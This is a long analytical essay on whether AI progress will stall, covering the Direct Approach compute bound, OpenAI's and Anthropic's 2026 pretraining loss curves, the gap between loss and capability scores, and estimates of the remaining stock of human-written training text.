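In 2023, language models that beat people at next-token prediction could not do most people's jobs, so better-than-human prediction is not enough for transformative capability.

That is true, but the Direct Approach compares models with people as writers, not as predictors. People are bad at guessing what a stranger will write next, partly because it helps to know a huge number of names, phrases and spelling habits. But an expert's own paper is by definition a sample of expert writing, so it has no excess loss. A model can therefore predict tokens better than any person and still write text that an ideal judge can tell from a person's within a sentence.

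Models overtake people at prediction at a much higher loss than the one at which an ideal judge could no longer tell a model's paper from a person's. The objection does show that between those two levels, loss alone cannot establish whether a model could do a given job. Two models with the same loss may even differ in ability. The Direct Approach supports premise 2 only near the irreducible loss, and nobody has trained a model that gets that low.

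### The bound and the models of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI has not published the amount of compute, but Our World in Data reports an Epoch AI estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest in Epoch AI's database and nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, also puts Astra at nearly 10²⁷, and GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵. By these estimates, Astra took about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4, but about a hundred-millionth of the skeptic's 10³⁵ FLOP.

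Models of this generation already produce research mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems. In at least one field, AI has begun to do the kind of work that the skeptic thought would require 10³⁵ FLOP, using eight orders of magnitude less compute.

Better algorithms explain some of the gap, because the Direct Approach measures compute in terms of the methods of 2022 and 2023. Epoch AI's 2023 model started from a historical rate of improvement in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, three and a half years of progress would make Astra's compute worth about 25 times as much, or roughly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The remaining gap would be more than six orders of magnitude.

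Much of the rest probably reflects the difference between doing good work and imitating people perfectly. If all of Astra's compute had gone into pretraining by Chinchilla's recipe, the refitted formula would give an excess loss of about 0.04, and an ideal judge would need about 55 tokens to recognise the model's writing. But the estimate of Astra's compute is meant to include later training too, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's mathematics while making its prose less like ordinary human text. Training compute is also an unreliable guide to ability from one model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5.

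Success in mathematics does not imply the ability to automate most cognitive work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but OpenAI left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because the proof is in the text and a program can often check it.

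The skeptic mistook an upper bound for a forecast. The Direct Approach implies that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough if its assumptions hold, but the skeptic said "we'll need" that much. This affects premise 3, because the skeptic's 100,000-fold increase in text follows from a target of 10³⁵ FLOP. A target of 10²⁹ FLOP would require only about a 100-fold increase. We can't tell from an upper bound which target is closer to the real requirement.

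The results in mathematics don't confirm premise 2 either, because they came from models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning and whose loss was probably well above the irreducible loss. They are evidence against a different claim, that a model must get very close to the irreducible loss to have transformative capability. The case for a stall depends on that claim, but the Direct Approach never supported it.

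## What the laboratories' own loss curves show

By late 2024, many people in the industry suspected that pretraining had begun to stall. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters the same month that results from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December he told a research conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on.

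OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model so far. Many users liked its writing and general knowledge. But it did much worse at competition mathematics than o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, and each input token cost developers 30 times as much as with GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. People who already doubted scaling took this as confirmation, but outsiders couldn't tell what had gone wrong because OpenAI had not published the model's loss. The result would be evidence against premise 1 if GPT-4.5 was no better at prediction, and against premise 2 if it predicted better but was hardly more capable.

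### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI published the missing figures 21 months later. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), described most of modern AI as ways to harness one process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He therefore wanted AI companies to track how good their compressors were using a common measure, perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 has, on average, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

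The figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI tested each one as a base model, meaning after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The test text was a fixed sample of code from OpenAI's own codebase, held out of training.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and more recent models have gone below 0.8. In terms of the average probability (geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token, GPT-3.5 managed 37 per cent, GPT-4 40 per cent, and a model at 0.8 would manage 45 per cent. These losses can't be compared with the figures for Chinchilla, because code is easier to predict than web text.

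Pachocki also wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative capabilities should follow at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, which correspond to a perplexity of about 2.

Nothing in a scaling law makes 0.68 special, though. Pachocki matched the earlier abilities to losses after the fact, and the next range is extrapolated from a handful of models on one set of code. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

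### Three flat years and a steep one

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ratio could be from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. At the faster rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in about six, if a trend based on less than a year of models continues.

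The slower line averages over a period of very uneven progress. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, more than the line falls in three years. Then progress nearly stopped. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

The main exception was GPT-4.5, with a loss of about 0.876. It predicted better than GPT-4, but the improvement was less than half the size of the previous one. The reports of late 2024 were therefore right that OpenAI's pretraining gains had shrunk, but they were a poor basis for predicting what would happen next.

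### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, the faster fall in loss could be the start of a feedback loop. Coding agents may be helping researchers find better training methods, which produce better models, which make better agents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks there could be an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to them. But this forecast is for the year after the break, and a steeper curve alone can't show whether people or AI did the research behind it.

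The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw suggests that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its technical problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and quickly scaled up on computing power it had been unable to use well before. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is long enough for another very large training run. gw doesn't claim to know that the explanation is correct, but treats it as the default until another explanation fits better.

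GPT-4.5's position on the curve supports this view. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had a similar loss, so the steep part of the curve began with OpenAI returning to a level it had first reached in early 2025. If we track only the lowest loss so far, it fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.876 in February 2025, or by 0.04 to 0.05 a year. It then fell to 0.76 by November 2026 at the latest, or by about 0.07 a year, so the pace less than doubled. This is arithmetic on three points rather than a proper fit, and it depends heavily on one unusually expensive model. Still, it suggests that much of the sevenfold change reflects how flat the curve was before 2026.

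The measurements may also be misleading. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. Ord also objects that developers have increasingly emphasised code in training, so newer models might improve faster on code than on other text.

Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested part of this objection on models that anyone can download. He measured their losses on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, so results on code are less likely to be badly unrepresentative. However, Ivanov did not have OpenAI's models or its test set.

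An uncorrected change of tokenizer could have made the flat years of the curve look flatter than they were. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, and it is unclear whether the published figures allow for it. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token would be equivalent to 0.859 under the old one, and the uncorrected figures would barely show a real improvement over GPT-4. The 2024 change would not explain a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

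The best check so far is Anthropic's own loss curve, which Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 scaling-law study, gave in reply to Pachocki on 4 December. Anthropic measured its models on its own code, so we can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, as Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

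That weakens two of the simpler explanations, because neither a quirk of OpenAI's test set nor OpenAI's recovery from failed training runs would speed up Anthropic's curve. But the long flat stretch seems to have been mostly OpenAI's own problem, and the acceleration the two companies share is probably much smaller than sevenfold. AI assistance and larger training runs could each explain some of that shared acceleration, but neither company's curve separates their effects.

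### Same loss, very different ability

Kaplan's reply also contained the clearest evidence that loss leaves out a lot. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
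|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o3 scored 22 points higher. The best models gain about 16.6 points a year on the ordinary ECI, so a gap of that size equals roughly 16 months of progress. Lorica attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning, which the loss figures don't reflect at all because they were measured on the base model. Reinforcement learning can't be credited with the whole effect, because developers also began to let models use much more computing power per answer at around the same time, as Epoch AI notes.

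The same table helps to explain why GPT-4.5 disappointed people. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, so the extra pretraining seems to have made the model somewhat more capable. But reinforcement learning had produced larger gains in reasoning models built on weaker base models, and people could already use those at a far lower price.

Anthropic's own models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

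Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens without improvement in loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and predicted each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that gain (52 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75) did not depend on lower loss.

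This suggests that if pretraining stopped improving, progress might slow to perhaps half its pace rather than stop. Ivanov is not sure that the figure applies to the leading closed models, especially if developers could improve their models only through later training. The data cover only 18 months, so they can't show how long reinforcement learning would keep producing gains if the base model never improved.

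### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the curve to support his proposal that AI companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

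Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, as the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows. Developers could also change the reported loss by training the model or formatting the test differently. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on any text containing one but could still be very capable. A limit on loss would also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He would rather track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

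These objections are about regulation, but the first two also matter for premise 2. If developers can change a model's ability and its loss independently, then no single loss value can mark the point at which a model becomes transformative.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sudden fall in loss should show up in their scores. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the further fall from 0.876 to 0.76 would add about 41 points. The usual trend of 16.6 points a year would add about 29 over the same 21 months, from all causes together. One pair of models is a poor basis for a forecast, but the comparison explains why researchers found it odd that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index had a visible break in early 2026.

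Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that had less review than the organisation's reports. They think ability depends on how well a model predicts each token and how well it uses additional tokens to work through a problem. A model could get better at the second by learning to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, with almost no change in its base model's loss. Both indices let models write at length, so both kinds of improvement raise a model's score.

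On this view, OpenAI's scores rose in 2024 and 2025 mainly because its models learned to use more tokens well, and in 2026 more of the rise came from better base models. Total progress could then be steady even though each kind came in bursts. Techkoll stresses that this is only a hypothesis. It requires one kind of progress to slow at about the time the other sped up. That might be a coincidence, or it might happen because a company moved staff and computing power from one stage of training to the other.

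The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024) that the ECI scores of the best models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. That speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's had a similar one only in late 2025.

nostalgebraist doubts the view that coding agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, because agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, and each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Perhaps Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If so, the scores mostly reflected when each company learned to use that method, and OpenAI's base models had hardly improved when its scores began rising faster.

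Epoch AI found one index, built from the coding test WeirdML V2, on which progress did not speed up in 2024. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If METR's hypothesis is right, scores on tests that leave little room for extra work should track the base model's loss more closely than the ECI does, which would make these tests useful for detecting a break in the trend in 2026.

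### The missing compute figures

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's curve as evidence that pretraining still works, and the basic point seems right. A model close to the irreducible loss would improve more and more slowly, whereas OpenAI's improved faster. The floor for this kind of code must also be below 0.76, since a model has already reached that loss. But Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. The published curves show how loss changed over time, while Premise 1 is about how it changes with scale.

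Suppose that GPT-6 Astra's base model had a loss of 0.80. Scaling could then be on schedule or well behind it, depending on the floor for OpenAI's code. By outside estimates, Astra took about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4, which in the refitted Chinchilla formula roughly halves the excess loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.67, GPT-4 had an excess of 0.24, and halving it would bring the loss to 0.79, so compute alone would explain nearly all the improvement. If the floor is 0.50, the loss should have fallen to about 0.71, and 0.80 would be a serious shortfall. Code may also follow a different curve from web text, which adds to the uncertainty.

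Better data and methods also make loss curves harder to interpret. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for the same benchmark results by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods cut it by a further factor of 3.7, for a combined factor of about 44. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, around a hundred-millionth of the estimate for Astra, so the factors may be quite different for leading models. But if similar gains carry over, a company's loss could fall for years without any increase in compute, and the falling curve would be little evidence of whether scaling still helped.

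The flat years are equally hard to interpret. If gw is right that OpenAI could not get larger runs to work, then the company was not really scaling up for most of that time, and its flat losses are not evidence that the scaling law failed. They do show that a company can have the chips and the money and still fail to train a larger model, a practical risk that the formula leaves out.

The evidence for premise 2 supports a weaker claim than Patel's believer made. Ability has risen as base models have improved, but every recent model on the curve has also gone through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 comes closest to testing pretraining alone, and its loss was only 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's, far too small a difference to show what a much lower loss would bring.

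## How much human text exists and how far it stretches

The skeptic got a 100,000-fold shortage by comparing the text that a 10³⁵ FLOP training run would need with the text that models had already used, which was about 5 trillion tokens in 2023. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training dataset at 4.9 trillion. The comparison doesn't measure a shortage, because those tokens were a small part of the world's good text.

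People who say that AI is running out of text may mean that no more text exists, that the remaining text is too poor to help, or that developers have no legal right to use it. These limits allow for very different amounts of text. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 3,100 trillion tokens of text, including closed platforms. Search engines can reach about 510 trillion of them, and perhaps a fifth of those are good enough to train on.

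### How Epoch AI counted the text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues predicted that language models would use up the supply of high-quality text by 2024. They then rewrote the paper using a different method and moved the most likely date to 2028.

The new method starts with the number of pages in Google's index, estimated at 250 billion, though it could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Together, these figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Accounting for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

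Much of this text is spam, boilerplate and other low-quality material. In earlier experiments, models did best when researchers discarded a large share of their web text, so Villalobos and colleagues judged that between 10 and 40 per cent of it was usable after duplicates were removed. They then multiplied the usable amount by three to five, because a model can benefit from training on the same text several times. The result is an "effective stock" of around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

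The figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes repeated readings of the same text, so adding a further gain for reading it four times counts that gain twice. The number of distinct good tokens is probably between 60 trillion and 100 trillion.

The first version of the paper had found only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) attribute the increase to two findings. Carefully filtered web pages train models better than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold, and models can train on the same text more than once, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The estimate therefore grew about thirtyfold, although people had not written much more. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2024) that the use of human text resembled a "literal gold rush". The comparison also fits the revised estimate,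 though he may not have meant it to, because better mining methods make previously unwanted rock usable as ore.

The 2024 figures were still in use in February 2026, when Eric Tramel, a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, relied on them in a university lecture titled *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*.

### When models would have read it all

To estimate when a single training run would use the whole stock of text, Villalobos and colleagues projected dataset growth in two ways. They extended the historical trend of 2.4 times a year, starting from 10 trillion tokens. They also forecast training compute and calculated how much text it would require at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They gave the two projections equal weight and estimated that the most likely year was 2028, with an 80 per cent range from 2026 to 2032. The run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

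The date when the stock of human text runs out depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. Many "overtrain", training a smaller model on more text than they would under Chinchilla's recipe, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. A model overtrained by a factor of five has five times as many tokens per parameter and uses about 2.2 times as much text for the same compute. If every leading developer overtrained by a factor of five, the stock would last until 2027, but at a factor of 100 it would have lasted only until 2025.

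Developers who disclose their datasets have not used that much text. Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used 30 trillion. In 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 33 trillion, as The Decoder reported, and Microsoft (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. Its tokenizer fits more text into each token, so the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with other tokenizers.

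The largest disclosed datasets have hardly changed in size in over a year, after a long period in which Epoch AI measured growth of 3.7 times a year. Developers may be running short of good text, or they may have found better uses for the compute, such as reinforcement learning. Some of the reported sizes also include text that a model wrote or rewrote, and some count a repeated passage every time it appears in training.

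The companies with the largest models don't publish dataset sizes, so outsiders can only estimate a range. If all of GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP had gone into pretraining by Chinchilla's recipe, the model would have trained on about 56 trillion tokens, or a fifth of the effective stock. But Patel and Han say that leading models may be overtrained by a factor of up to 100. At that extreme, Astra would have trained on about 560 trillion tokens, nearly twice the effective stock, and much of that text would have to be synthetic, heavily repeated or of low quality.

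For a model trained by Chinchilla's recipe, the forecast has held up well. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 53 times Astra's compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, someone will reach that scale in about two and a half years, or early 2029.

### Good text and lawful text

Whether a page is good enough to train on depends on the size of the model, since larger models do best with less filtering. Patel and Han suggest that a very large model might do best with everything even remotely useful, because training would separate the useful text from the noise. If they are right, the usable share of the web rises as models grow, possibly above the 40 per cent that Villalobos and colleagues took as their upper limit.

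Training on text of middling quality can also work better than training on the best text for a tenth time. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) compared the top 1 per cent of a web collection with a broader band just below it. After 30 billion tokens, models trained repeatedly on the smaller set had a loss of 2.80 on high-quality text, compared with 2.33 for models trained on the larger, slightly worse set.

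Some kinds of text are much scarcer than the total suggests. Chinese accounts for only 1.3 per cent of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. TMTPost reported in July 2026 that AI companies have been buying used books in orders of up to a million copies.

Some good sources are also producing less new text. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, a public forum whose answers are excellent training material. Huxiu (2026) reported that the number had fallen below 50,000 within two years of ChatGPT's release because people had started asking chatbots instead. The old answers remain available, but there will be fewer answers about future software.

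The legal limit is the hardest to estimate. Social networks and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens, so developers who could use all of it would have several times as much raw text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would delay running out of text by only about a year and a half. They doubted that anyone would manage to use it all, because training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy and competing companies control the data. Casual messages are also probably worse training material than web pages.

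The law could also shrink the public stock. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens does not exclude pages whose owners object to AI training. Microsoft describes its 30 trillion tokens as publicly available and licensed human-generated data, and DeepSeek also says it trains on public and licensed material, but a page can be public even if its owner never agreed to its use in training. If the owners of half the good pages withdrew them, the stock would fall by 0.3 orders of magnitude. That loss is small compared with the gap the skeptic described, but it would matter more if the missing half contained most of the books, journals and newspapers.

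### The size of the shortfall

A training run of C FLOP needs √(20C/6) tokens, assuming 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token. The table applies this formula to four amounts of compute. Two of these amounts come from the Direct Approach with the refitted Chinchilla constants and differ only in the judge's assumed slowdown.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Origin of the figure | Tokens needed | Multiple of 300 trillion |
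|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Estimate for GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 0.2 |
| 4 × 10²⁸ | Judge 53 times slower than ideal | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 |
| 4 × 10³² | Judge 10 times slower than ideal | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ | 120 |
| 10³⁵ | The skeptic's target | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1,900 |

The skeptic's target requires about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ tokens. That is five orders of magnitude more than the 5 trillion used in 2023, but only about 3.3 orders more than the effective stock. The second gap is smaller mostly because the effective stock includes text that already existed in 2023 but that models had not yet used.

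Even the 3,100 trillion tokens on the whole internet would not close a 1,900-fold shortfall, because they would cover less than 1 per cent of the requirement. People uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and at the higher rate they would need more than a thousand years to produce the rest. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people paid to type 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. They would need about 6,600 years to meet the requirement. Premise 3 is therefore correct if transformative capability takes 10³⁵ FLOP by Chinchilla's recipe.

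At the median slowdown of 53, however, the shortage almost disappears, because a model would need only slightly more text than the effective stock to pass such a judge. The size of the shortage depends far more on the choice of target than on any plausible revision of the stock.

### What reading everything would achieve

A developer who runs out of text can still build a larger model. In the refitted formula, limited text adds 2,085/D^0.366 to the loss, where D is the number of training tokens. For the entire stock of 300 trillion tokens, this is about 0.0105 nats, which would be the whole excess loss of a model with unlimited parameters. Chinchilla's excess loss was 0.157 nats, so such a model would have about 93 per cent less.

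Villalobos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using the opposite approach, fixing the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and increasing the size of the model. The improvement was equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, and then it levelled off.

An ideal judge would need only about 220 tokens to detect an excess of 0.0105 nats. A judge at least 26 times slower than ideal would not detect it in a paper of 5,600 tokens, and Epoch AI's staff guessed that a judge would more likely than not be that slow. At 10³⁵ FLOP, the excess would be about 0.0015 nats, roughly a seventh as large.

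The figure of 0.0105 nats is also a long extrapolation, because the runs behind the formula used at most 500 billion tokens, 1/600 of the stock. With the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the same calculation gives 0.031 nats. Xu and colleagues fitted a different formula to small models trained on the same data for as many passes as was useful. For an infinitely large model, they predict a loss of 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, where U is the number of distinct tokens, apparently in billions. At 300 trillion tokens, the second term is still 0.47 nats.

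That is 45 times the refitted Chinchilla figure, but it doesn't mean the model would be 45 times worse. The formula also has a far lower floor, 0.306 against 1.817, so it treats as learnable much of what the Chinchilla formula treats as noise. Its data went up to only 400 million tokens, which makes the extrapolation even longer. The two results mostly show how little anyone knows about the loss that would remain after training on all human text.

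The kind of error that remains matters as well as the amount. A larger model can't learn what the text hardly mentions. If models learn common patterns first, as the quantization theory proposes, the loss left by a shortage of text comes mostly from rare patterns, such as a technique that only a dozen people have written about. Much of an expert's knowledge is this rare, so it has very little effect on the loss averaged over all tokens.

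### Reading the same text again

An epoch is one full pass through the training dataset. Training for many epochs can cause overfitting, in which the model memorises passages instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. Its loss on the training text then keeps falling while its loss on other text rises.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect in 2023. Sedova and colleagues summarise the result: up to about four epochs do almost no harm compared with new text, useful gains continue until about 16, and they end at around 40. The usual formula for the value of repeated text is

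D_eff = U × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))]

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of epochs and D_eff is the amount of new text that would be equally useful. The constant r₁ determines how quickly repetition loses value. If r₁ is 15, D_eff is 3.7U after four epochs, 10.5U after 16 and 14.9U after 40. It can't exceed 16U, however many epochs are run.

The effective stock already allows for training on the text three to five times, so continuing to 16 epochs would add a further factor of about three at best. Villalobos and colleagues left out these extra epochs because they take a great deal of compute and bring diminishing returns.

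Leading models may tolerate less repetition than this. Most are now mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Each sub-network sees only a fraction of the training text, so it has less variety to learn from and memorises more easily. Tramel says practitioners find that training for more than about two epochs harms these models more than ordinary ones. If two epochs is the limit, the effective stock is closer to 150 trillion tokens than to 300 trillion.

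Scarce text can be repeated more times when it is a small part of a larger mixture. Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models, with 101 million to 805 million parameters, on a limited amount of one kind of text and an unlimited supply of another. In the main experiment, which mixed German with English, training could repeat the German 15 to 20 times before the model's German got worse, because there was fresh English in between. With 50 million German tokens, the best mixture was 9.5 per cent German for the smallest model and 1.9 per cent for one about five times larger that trained for much longer. Both models repeated the German about 20 times.

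The larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss than the smaller ones. This result is useful for mathematics, medicine or Swahili, where a developer has a little excellent text and plenty of other material. It doesn't increase the total amount of text available, because the method needs new text to mix in.

### Learning more from each passage

A developer can also change the training method so that a model is less likely to memorise its data. The standard tool is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so the model keeps only the adjustments that the data repeatedly support.

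In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. The best weight decay was about 30 times the usual setting. They also built ensembles by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, which helps because the models make somewhat different mistakes, some of which cancel out. With 200 million tokens, the best combination of these methods did as well as their baseline would have done with about five times as much text. A single smaller model trained to imitate the ensemble kept most of its benefit.

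Diffusion language models seemed for a while to offer a different solution. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token from the ones before it. A diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, so the gaps in a given sentence change with each pass through the data. Two teams reported in 2025 that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when both were trained repeatedly on the same small dataset.

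Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger weight decay and found that most of diffusion's advantage vanished. The earlier experiments had mostly compared diffusion with a poorly tuned ordinary model. Xu and colleagues trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the ordinary model had a loss of 3.88 and the diffusion model 3.60. With much stronger weight decay, the ordinary model improved to 3.42 and the diffusion model to 3.48. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two are about equal.

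Random hiding still helped on its own. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict each token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with some of the earlier tokens hidden. This cut the loss of their largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, from 3.347 to 3.317, about the same gain as training on 1.3 times as much distinct text. The gain was larger in big models than in small ones.

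The same model's score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45 per cent to 55 per cent, but guessing gives 50. The improvement in loss is better evidence, since it appeared in every matched run.

These results all come from tiny datasets. The largest dataset in the study by Xu and colleagues had 400 million tokens, and leading models train on tens of thousands of times more. Kim and colleagues fitted a scaling law that predicts the advantage they found will persist with more text, but a fivefold gain at 200 million tokens is weak evidence of what would happen at 100 trillion.

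### Images, video and other data

Models can learn from more than text, and most leading ones already take in images. Villalobos and colleagues counted each image, and each second of video, as about 30 tokens of text. On that basis, the web holds about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, together roughly three times the raw text in the search index. They concluded that this was too little to prevent a shortage.

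The conversion generously assumes that a language model learns as much from a token of video as from a token of text. A film of waves on a beach contains plenty of data but very little reasoning. Some evidence suggests that when a model trains on an even mixture of different kinds of data, each kind improves what it learns from the others, but researchers would need scaling laws for this transfer before they could say how much text a given amount of video can replace.

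Scientific instruments produce far more data. One forecast was that genome sequencing would produce between 2 million and 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. Such data could be valuable for biology, but it is unclear whether it would make a model better at law or programming. Models might also learn from conversations with users or from the results of real experiments. Villalobos and colleagues think models will eventually have to do this to know more about the world than people have written down.

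### Better data and better models

Patel and Han's experiment, which combined the public recipes and datasets of 2019 to 2025, is the most direct measurement of how much pretraining has owed to its data. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages recommended by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier.

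The study used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks because it couldn't compare losses, as each dataset would have favoured its own kind of text. The gains from newer data (equivalent to 12.0 times the compute) and newer models (3.7 times) were almost independent, so a developer could have had either one without the other. Adding the two gains, with no interaction between them, explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

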